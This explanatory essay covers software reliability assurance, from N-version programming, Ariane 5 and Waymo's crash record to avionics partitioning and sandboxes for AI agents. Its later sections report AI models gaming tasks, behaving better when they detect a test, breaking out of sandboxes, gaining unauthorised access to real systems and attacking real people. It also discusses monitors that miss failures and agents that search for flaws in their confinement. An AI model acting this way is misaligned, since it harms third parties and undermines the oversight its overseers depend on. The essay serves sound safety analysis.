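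More than half of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests. Among the rest, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer.

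Changing the language or the company did not remove the problem. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agents, 87 of 158 did.

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful, because voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, and voting would have brought much less improvement. Voting worked well against a single bad program but could not correct a mistake that many programs shared.

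The experiment used only one small specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, cover more ground, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how often a voted system solved a problem completely. They compared the improvement with what independent failures would have given:

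| Programs in the vote | Average reliability | Share of the possible gain achieved | Share achieved if all come from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | — | — |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% |

Using different models helped most, using different languages helped a little, and changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones. This is a problem for safety equipment, which often has to work in extreme conditions.

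### Shared mistakes between language models

Companies also use language models to check other models' answers, so it matters whether models share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This avoids overstating their similarity, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right.

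On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

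Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. For models that are less certain, CAPA uses the probability each gives to every option.

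Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of this was deserved, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues found that some of the bias arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

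Both groups found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. Nogueira and colleagues found that in programming, by contrast, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, although programs from the same strong model still failed together. The studies measured different things, and some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests may come from errors in the answer key, since two good models can both choose a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. The models in the 2025 studies are also old now. It is therefore unclear whether better models will share more or fewer of their mistakes, but none of the four studies found that failures were close to independent overall.

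### What could restore diversity

Choosing models from different families helps, but not much. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a company and an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 14 percentage points. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. Nogueira and colleagues did find some unusually good combinations, such as GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer would therefore do better to measure how often particular models fail together than to rely on which companies made them.

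None of these studies isolated the effect of training data. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, so their developers cannot easily train them on separate data. The developer of a narrow network has more control over what it learns from. For the learned shutdown function in the chemical reactor, one team could train a network on simulated temperatures and another on pressures recorded at a real plant. This resembles Littlewood and Miller's forced diversity. Changing only the architecture is less promising. When Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks in 2020, networks of different designs made very similar mistakes, while the overlap between the networks' mistakes and people's was little more than chance.

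The company could also test the two networks as one system, which avoids assuming that they fail independently. To support the claim that the pair misses no more than one runaway reaction in 2,000, it would need a run of about 6,000 representative demands in which at least one network responded correctly to each. This is feasible for a narrow network with a fixed function, if the tests don't come from the simulator used to train both networks.

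For a general-purpose agent, a second language model that reviews each action is a much weaker form of diverse redundancy. If the agent attempts a harmful action in one task in 1,000, and the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten in ordinary tests, multiplying the two rates suggests that a harmful action will get through in one task in 10,000. But the agent's mistakes are more likely than average to be ones the reviewer would also make. If the reviewer misses half of them, the true rate is one in 2,000. The reviewer still stops half of the harmful actions, so it may be worth having, but its developer should measure the miss rate on actions the agent actually proposed. Even that rate could change when either model is updated or the agent receives a new kind of task.

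Components that did not learn their behaviour are more likely to fail independently of a network. A mechanical relief valve does not share a network's training data, and a fixed pressure limit does not depend on how either network interprets the temperature readings. When developers can give only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that something else in the system, such as a thoroughly verified guard, compensate for it. They found no mention of diversity or defence in depth in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. A simple checker can cover the whole hazard in the reactor because engineers know which pressure is dangerous. Fixed rules can stop an AI agent from making payments above a limit or deleting a database, but they cannot recognise every harmful email or subtly wrong report. For those, the second channel has to be another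 model or a person.

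## Ariane 5 and software trusted because it had worked before

A manufacturer that reuses a program may offer the program's years of trouble-free service as evidence that it is dependable enough for a safety function. Engineers call this argument "proven in use". It is sensible because long service reveals faults that reviews and tests have missed, while new code introduces new ones. But a service record covers only one program in one kind of use. The first Ariane 5, a European space rocket, exploded because its developers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without checking how the new rocket's flight path would affect it.

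### The first flight of Ariane 5

The rocket lifted off from Kourou, in French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), everything was normal until about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. Two inertial reference units, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, tracked the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside as a standby. They sent their measurements to a main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The units' design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

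One part of this software aligned the unit before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running until 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. On earlier Ariane rockets, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, engineers could resume it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

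The alignment program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The unit's computer then reported a fault and shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The alignment program would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

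The standby unit could not take over because it ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away and triggered the self-destruct system.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a flight path, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The full flight simulations used software models instead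 of the real units. The Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A ground test with simulated accelerations from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault.

A short formula shows why the earlier record was no help. Suppose that a share ε of the inputs in the new use are of a kind that never occurred in the old one, that the program fails on a proportion q of them, and that the other inputs follow the old distribution. Then

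p(new use) = (1 − ε) × p(old use) + ε × q.

On Ariane 4 the horizontal speed never reached the limit, so the probability of failure from this fault was 0. On Ariane 5 every normal flight would exceed the limit and fail as a result, so ε and q were both 1. The failure probability went from 0 to 1 with no change to the program, and a thousand more successful Ariane 4 launches would not have changed that.

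### What the standards require of a record

The Ariane engineers made no formal proven-in-use claim, and the IEC had not yet published IEC 61508. The standard's rules for such claims would at least have directed them to compare the old conditions of use with the new ones. Where the conditions differ, the developer must show that the differences do not make a dangerous fault too likely. The developer must also analyse operating experience with a specific configuration of a component that has clearly limited functions, and show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the safety functions that will use it.

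The statistics rest on the rule for failure-free operation and are in Annex D of Part 7, the annex that Ladkin and Littlewood wanted to replace. A separate technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, covers the reuse of existing software. It was a draft when Ladkin and Littlewood wrote in early 2015, and its proposed requirements referred to Annex D. The IEC published it in 2016.

DO-178 calls this kind of evidence "service history". The authorities may accept a record of use in place of some of the usual evidence if it demonstrates equivalent safety. The developer must show that somebody tracked the software's versions, that operators reported problems reliably, that the old environment is relevant to the new one, and that later changes have not invalidated the record. Pothon lists service history among the topics that DO-178C revised because the earlier description was unclear.

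### One hundred million hours without a failure

Neither standard accepts operating hours alone, but assessors told Ladkin that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and conclude that their software was good enough for a particular SIL.

Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a company that wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing real-time operating system. The safety function runs continuously, and the company has detailed logs of about 100 million hours (11,400 years) without a failure of that function. This is more than three times the 30 million hours that a SIL 3 claim needs at 95% confidence.

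An operating system's response can depend on anything that has happened since it started. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat everything it receives between start-up and shut-down, including the relative timing, as one very long input. Very probably, no such input has occurred twice. The company would have to show that the inputs in the new application follow the same distribution as those in the logs, and Ladkin and Littlewood say it "remains a mystery" to them how anyone could do this.

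Past runs can support a claim about new runs that differ in detail, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters can be used to estimate the opinions of voters who weren't polled. The claim that exactly the logged inputs would have to occur again is therefore an overstatement. But the new runs have to come from the same population as the old ones. The logs record whatever earlier customers happened to do with the operating system, and the way a new safety function uses it is not a random draw from those uses.

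Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that lets technicians look at its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the maintainers know this combination but the customer may not. In this mode, the software usually fails to perform its critical function. The maintainers leave maintenance sessions out of the operating record because they seem irrelevant to normal use. If the customer's application occasionally produces the combination, the software will usually fail when it does, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the record.

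Suppose the combination makes up one input in 10,000. In the formula above, ε is then 0.0001 and q is 1, so the software fails on at least one input in 10,000, however long its record. The formula also suggests a slightly more lenient rule than "identical". Unfamiliar inputs must make up a much smaller share of the total than the failure probability the developer wants to claim, unless there is other evidence that the program handles them correctly. This rule is demanding for a claim of 10⁻⁴ and hardly differs from the strict rule for much lower figures.

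The mathematics also requires that runs do not affect one another. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents as a starting point for generating random numbers. When somebody added code to clear that memory, the random-number generator stopped working properly. The generator needs the leftover data, but those data also connect each run to the previous one. Memory within a single run is not a problem. For example, a function that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings, but engineers can treat the whole series as one input.

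A program's record can also depend on a condition in its surroundings that nobody thought to log. The developers of one moderately critical program assured assessors that it did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Its earlier record would have been a poor guide to how it behaved without GPS.

The probability of failure must also stay constant over time. An update can change it, so logs that combine several versions of an operating system are not a record of any one version.

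Finally, the record must include every failure, even one that another fault has masked. If operators notice only a share d of failures, then n hours without a recorded failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most

3 / (d × n)

instead of 3/n. If they notice one failure in ten, the company's 100 million hours support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is only SIL 2. If nobody knows what share they notice, the record supports no figure at all.

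### Waymo's safety record

Driverless taxis are a good test of these conditions because they depend heavily on learned components and have driven a long way in ordinary traffic. Waymo, which operates them, publishes its crash record and compares it with human driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

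| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark for the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the assumptions that Waymo's crashes occur randomly at a constant rate and that the human rate is known exactly. The second assumption matters little because the human figures cover billions of miles. The counts include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

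The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of these are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. But the benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims, covering 25 million miles, used recent car models as a stricter benchmark and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

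Waymo produced the main comparison itself, although anyone can repeat it from the public data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a smaller reduction than in Waymo's own figures.

The record meets the condition on detecting failures fairly well. A crash that injures somebody is hard to miss, the cars' sensors record it, and federal rules require Waymo to report it. But Waymo needs a police report to count an injury as serious, and it marks the case as unknown if the report is not available in time. With only three serious crashes on record, one or two such cases would make a noticeable difference. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which a Waymo car may have played a part but was not hit, because police data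 on human drivers leave them out too.

The input distribution limits the claim much more. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record is no evidence about driving in snow. The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. On roads where front-to-rear crashes are a larger share of the total, the overall reduction would probably be smaller. Dividing the data by place soon leaves too little to judge. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A service no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of recording none.

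Waymo also updates its software, and its main results combine all releases. Waymo explains that separate results would be statistically weaker, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' emergency braking systems in the same way. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect, but it does not show that the latest release is safe, because a release worse than earlier ones would barely affect the total at first. Waymo relies on a separate safety case for that and tests each candidate release before approving it. The crash record therefore supports confidence in how Waymo develops and approves software, together with the remote staff who help its cars in unusual situations.

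Waymo could do more to check each release separately. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so if a release drove 14 million miles without one, Waymo could be 95% confident that its serious crash rate was below the human average. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At 4 million a week, the fleet would cover that distance in less than a month if every car used the release. The check would not work for deaths, which are so much rarer that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, even with all releases combined.

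### General-purpose agents

For a narrow network that acts only on demand, the main obstacle is that demands are rare. The chemical company could freeze its learned shutdown function, reset it after each use and record every rise in pressure. But a reactor needs the function only once in ten years. Even if 100 identical plants pooled their records, they would take 600 years to collect the 6,000 demands needed to support a failure probability of one in 2,000.

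A popular AI agent, by contrast, accumulates operating hours easily but meets hardly any of the other conditions. A million copies running at once log 300 million hours in 12.5 days. If no copy failed in that time, the record would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Developers often replace a model within months, and the new one can behave quite differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that made cheating easy. Version 5.1 took the forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. This was an improvement, but it shows that one version's record is a poor guide to the next version's behavior. Developers and customers can also create a different system by changing an agent's instructions or tools while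 keeping the same model.

Uses change just as quickly. A company that buys an agent to summarise documents may later let it send emails and then approve refunds. New kinds of task can soon make up several per cent of the total, which is far too large a share to support any claim of a very low failure rate. Outsiders may also deliberately create unfamiliar inputs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

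Many of an agent's failures are harder to notice than an exploded rocket or a dented car, because a subtly wrong report looks much like a correct one. People with complete records can still miss serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. The scan had missed some transcripts, and staff did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August.

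Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the review found no further cases as serious as the four. Such cases therefore seem rare, at least in tests, although a Claude reviewer might overlook the same things as the Claude models it was reviewing. Most customers do not put nearly this much effort into searching their records.

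Detection may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. An operator who has measured the share of failures that its monitors catch cannot assume that the figure holds for a newer model.

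Developers might try to fill gaps in the operating record with tests, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the same experiment, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Version 5.1 hardly changed, cheating in 53% of runs instead of 57%, but version 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. If every test of version 5.2 contained such a clue, testers would measure about a fifth of the cheating rate that users would experience. The result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the clue most likely to have an effect.

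Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that recognising a test had influenced something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results for the effect without that information.

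Test recognition resembles Ladkin and Littlewood's hidden maintenance mode, because certain inputs switch the software to a different behaviour and the record comes from only one of the two. The maintenance mode is easier to deal with, because the software's maintainers know which inputs switch it on and can tell the customer. Nobody designed a model's response to tests, so nobody has a list of the inputs that trigger it.

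Records of real work avoid part of this problem, but a model can also mistake real work for a test. During a cybersecurity test at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model's reasoning often treated the targets as simulated and gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model appeared to believe that nothing was real.

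### A narrower claim that use could support

A record of use can still support a modest claim about an agent that does one job under fixed conditions. Suppose a company uses an agent to copy amounts from suppliers' invoices into its accounts. The company keeps the model, instructions and tools unchanged and clears the agent's memory after each invoice. It then picks 3,000 processed invoices at random, and staff enter the amounts again without seeing the agent's figures. If every amount matches, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent gets at most one invoice in 1,000 wrong.

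With a random sample, operators no longer have to notice every failure, because the staff only have to find the mistakes in the invoices they check. Since the company chooses the sample afterwards, the agent cannot predict which invoices they will check. The staff must still be accurate enough that they rarely make the same mistake as the agent.

The claim covers only invoices like those in the sample. If 2% of next year's invoices come from new suppliers with unfamiliar layouts, the formula allows an error rate of up to 2.1%, about 21 times the original figure. The company could have staff handle new suppliers' invoices until it has checked enough of them. It would also need separate protection against fraud, because a criminal can design an invoice to be unlike anything in the record.

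When the model changes, the company has to check a new sample. This is practical for a claim of one in 1,000, but a claim of one in a million would require checking 3 million invoices for every new version. If the company rents the model from a developer, the developer may withdraw the old version before the record is long enough to be useful. If the model's weights are downloadable, the company can keep running the same version for as long as it likes.

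## Integrated avionics with critical and uncritical software on one computer

Reviews, tests and service records all cost more as software becomes more critical, so manufacturers try to keep the critical part small. This is difficult when critical and uncritical programs share a computer, because a fault in one program can stop or corrupt another. Partitioning prevents this by protecting each program's memory and timing from faults in the others. Airliners have depended on it since the 1990s, and developers of AI agents now use a similar method called sandboxing.

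### From separate computers to shared ones

In older airliners, each function, such as the autopilot, had its own computers. Rushby's report for NASA and the FAA, *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), explains that this arrangement contained faults without any special effort, because the functions shared very little except the data they exchanged. In an example Rushby gave in 2011, a faulty autopilot could pass false data to the flight management computers, but they could still do their own calculations and exchange messages.

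The arrangement also wasted equipment. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and each needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. A spare processor for one function could not serve another, so a single faulty processor might keep the aircraft on the ground. Separate functions also coordinated badly. The autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, but a change in either affects the other, so the two systems kept disturbing each other.

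The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, was the first airliner to combine many functions on shared computers, a design called integrated modular avionics. Honeywell's *Airplane Information Management System (AIMS)* lists the cockpit displays, flight management and thrust management among the shared system's functions. According to APEX's *Ahead by a Century*, the system had 613,000 lines of code, almost a quarter of all the software on the aircraft. Boeing kept the primary flight computers separate.

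Sharing a computer creates new ways for a fault to spread from one program to another. Rushby cites the loss of Phobos 1, a Soviet Mars probe, in which data from a keyboard overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Without partitioning, every program on the computer would have to meet the objectives for the most critical one. Manufacturers would then have a reason to leave out useful extras, such as continuous self-tests or information messages for the pilots.

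### How partitioning works

A small program called the kernel controls the processor and gives each application its own partition. Only the kernel runs in privileged mode. Applications run in a restricted mode, where they cannot use dangerous instructions such as the one that halts the processor.

While a program runs, a circuit called the memory management unit checks every memory access against a table the kernel has set up. If the program tries to write outside its own memory, the circuit blocks the write and hands control to the kernel. On most processors, programs operate sensors and actuators by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the same check stops one program from commanding another's equipment.

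The kernel also divides processor time among the partitions. In the simplest scheme, each partition gets a fixed slot, such as 20 milliseconds in every 100. The kernel sets a timer at the start of the slot and takes the processor back when the timer expires, even if the program has not finished. It then saves the program's state and loads the next program's state. A data transfer between a device and memory that one partition started can slow down memory during the next partition's slot. With fixed slots, Rushby therefore wants devices to stay inactive unless their own partition is running.

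Programs can exchange data only through channels that engineers have permitted in the system's configuration. The sender writes to a buffer that the receiver can read. Each pair of programs needs its own buffer so that one sender can't overwrite another's message. A program that requests data from another must also keep working while it waits, or a fault in the other program could block it indefinitely.

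When a program breaks one of these limits, the kernel can restart or stop its partition while the others keep running. Programs that relied on the failed program need a safe way to continue, such as using the last valid reading for a short time and then warning the pilots. If several partitions share a device, a separate partition has to manage it, because a program that fails while using the device directly could leave it locked or in an inconsistent state.

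### A schedule for two programs

Suppose that a Level A program that controls the rudder shares a processor with a Level D program that records flight data. The rudder program must run every 20 milliseconds and never needs more than 6. The engineers choose this cycle, which repeats 50 times a second:

| Milliseconds | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Rudder control (Level A) |
| 8 to 9 | Kernel switches partitions |
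| 9 to 19 | Flight data recording (Level D) |
| 19 to 20 | Kernel switches back |

The rudder program writes the rudder's position to a buffer that the recording program can read. The recording program has no channel back to the rudder program. The next table shows what happens if the recording program goes wrong.

| Fault in the recording program | Without partitioning | With partitioning |
|---|---|---|
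| It gets stuck in a loop | Rudder commands stop | The kernel takes over at 19 ms and the rudder program starts on time |
| It writes beyond its own memory | It may corrupt the rudder program | The memory management unit blocks the write |
| It sends a command to the rudder's actuator | The rudder may move | The memory management unit blocks the command |
| It tries to halt the processor | Everything stops | The processor rejects the instruction and the kernel takes over |

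The recording program can now do no worse than fail to record, so it has to meet only the 28 objectives in DO-178B for Level D instead of the 66 for Level A. The kernel has to meet Level A because the rudder depends on it, but engineers can use the same kernel for many applications. The schedule wastes at least a fifth of the processor's time, because the kernel spends 2 milliseconds of each cycle switching between programs and the rudder program leaves at least 2 milliseconds of its slot unused.

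### Rushby's criterion and the standards

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning. A shared system should prevent faults from spreading between partitions just as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, with a dedicated line for each permitted communication. Designers cannot test software on this imaginary system, so Rushby added a second version, in which the behaviour and performance of software in one partition must not depend on the software in the others. The rudder team can then test its program on the real computer while the other partitions are empty, and expect it to behave the same way once they are full.

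The second version works best for programs that do not communicate. If the recording program uses data from the rudder program, the rudder program will affect it, so the engineers also have to specify which effects they intend.

Rushby recommends partitioning even between two Level A programs. Showing that a program never does anything unintended is much harder than showing that it performs its intended function, and sharing a computer creates side effects that both teams may have overlooked.

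ARINC 653 defines the services that a partitioned operating system offers to applications, including time slots, communication ports and responses to errors. Developers can therefore move a program from one supplier's system to another's more easily. Compliance with the standard does not show that the partitions prevent applications from interfering with each other, and Rapita Systems quotes a warning against taking it as assurance of robust partitioning.

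DO-297 gives guidance on developing and certifying the whole shared system. According to Rushby, it requires robust partitioning, and beyond that it essentially asks manufacturers to show that each function works both alone and on a fully loaded computer. The FAA approves only complete aircraft and engines, because experience has taught it that many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Computer scientists might prefer to approve each part once and then combine the parts freely. The configuration file is another possible source of mistakes, since it can be hundreds of thousands of lines long.

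IEC 61508 applies the same principle to industrial equipment. All code on a computer must meet the SIL of the computer's most critical function unless developers show that the programs are independent in both memory and timing, or that any breach of that independence is controlled. An annex suggests techniques such as hardware memory protection and fixed time slots.

### Multicore processors

Fixed time slots work well on a processor that runs one program at a time. A multicore processor runs several at once, and its cores usually share the connection to memory. They often also share a cache, a small store of recently used data. A program on one core can therefore slow down a program on another without breaking any memory rule.

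In the example above, suppose that the recording program moves to a second core and runs alongside the rudder program. The rudder program spends 4 of its 6 milliseconds waiting for memory. If the recording program keeps the memory so busy that each access takes twice as long, the rudder program needs 2 + 8 = 10 milliseconds and overruns its 8-millisecond slot. In 2019 Bechtel and Yun wrote programs designed to cause this kind of interference on a popular embedded processor, and made a program on another core run more than 300 times slower. Dividing the cache between the cores did not prevent the slowdown.

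Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe now ask manufacturers to identify each way that cores can interfere with one another and to show that they have limited the effect. For example, a kernel can limit how often each core accesses memory, or leave the other cores idle while the most critical program runs. The second method is easier to justify but gives up much of the benefit of having several cores.

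### Wrong data on a permitted channel

Partitioning does not check whether the data on a permitted channel are correct. If the rudder program sends a wrong position, the kernel delivers it on time and intact, and the recorder stores it.

The consequences can be much worse than a bad recording. Rushby mentions an aircraft whose leading-edge slats, which help the wing produce lift at low speed, retracted during take-off. False signals that the thrust reversers had unlocked caused the retraction. The slats were meant to respond to such signals, so separate partitions would not have helped. The receiving program needs its own way to judge whether the data are plausible, such as a runtime monitor.

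### A neural network in a partition

A narrow network fits into a partition like any other program. The fuel network described earlier does the same arithmetic on every input, so its memory needs are fixed and its running time is easier to bound than that of many hand-written programs. If the company retrains it without making it larger, the new version needs new tests but cannot affect the memory or timing of programs in other partitions. Large networks are harder to fit in if they share a graphics processor or other accelerator with other programs, because the engineers then have to partition the accelerator too.

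*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends this kind of design. It advises engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes with external checks, and regulators to require or encourage partitioning in high-risk uses. But a partition around the fuel network protects only the other programs. If the network's job is to move fuel, it must be able to command the pumps, so it can still starve an engine. The network therefore keeps the assurance level of its function unless something outside it can stop a dangerous command.

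### Why an agent is harder to confine

The recording program in the schedule needs one small buffer, which it can only read. A general-purpose agent that writes software may need to read thousands of files, run programs, download other people's code and send its work to colleagues. Its developers usually put it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections it can use. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, so customers have a reason to remove it. An agent that is allowed to send emails can also send a harmful one without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

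An agent can also look for flaws in its confinement, whereas a program with an ordinary fault triggers them only by chance. Suppose one message in a trillion would trigger a mistake in the kernel. A faulty program that sends 100 random messages a second would take over 300 years, on average, to send one. An agent that can read the kernel's code might work out the right message and send it on the first day. The low failure probability therefore applies to random faults and gives no assurance against an agent that searches for flaws.

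Rushby compared partitioning with computer security. Partitioning protects working programs from faulty ones and relies on the working programs to take their own precautions, whereas security assumes that no program is trustworthy. For example, two programs might take turns using the same scratch memory, each ignoring whatever the other left behind. This is acceptable for partitioning but is a security flaw, because a program could read the leftovers. Rushby thought that hidden communication of this kind mattered little in avionics, because the sender and receiver would have to collude, and a fault is not a plausible cause of collusion. Collusion is more plausible between two agents that run on the same model, so a sandbox for agents has to meet the security standard as well.

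### What happened in 2026

Anthropic tested how often its models cross a boundary when they can, using a sandbox it had deliberately weakened (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
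| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures describe what the models did when the sandbox had a gap, so they do not measure how often a model would escape a well-built one. They also matter to ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

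Bloomfield and Rushby argue that trying to make AI itself trustworthy typically provides little credible assurance. The test results only partly support this. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is less than a twelfth of the rate for Mythos 5, so a developer can greatly reduce this behaviour by changing the model. But the remaining rate is high by the standards of safety equipment. If a model met 100 such gaps and had an independent 3.1% chance of using each, it would have about a 96% chance of using at least one. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

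Agents have also left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Besides the four cases described earlier, Anthropic found none as serious in about 481 million transcripts. The rate is far below 3% because most tasks give an agent neither a gap in its confinement nor a reason to use one.

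Because of the mistake in the set-up, Anthropic's models did not have to get past a working barrier. An aircraft manufacturer can make the same kind of mistake in a configuration file, but it must show the regulator evidence about its partitioning before the aircraft carries passengers. The European Commission began asking about the AI companies' incidents after they had happened.

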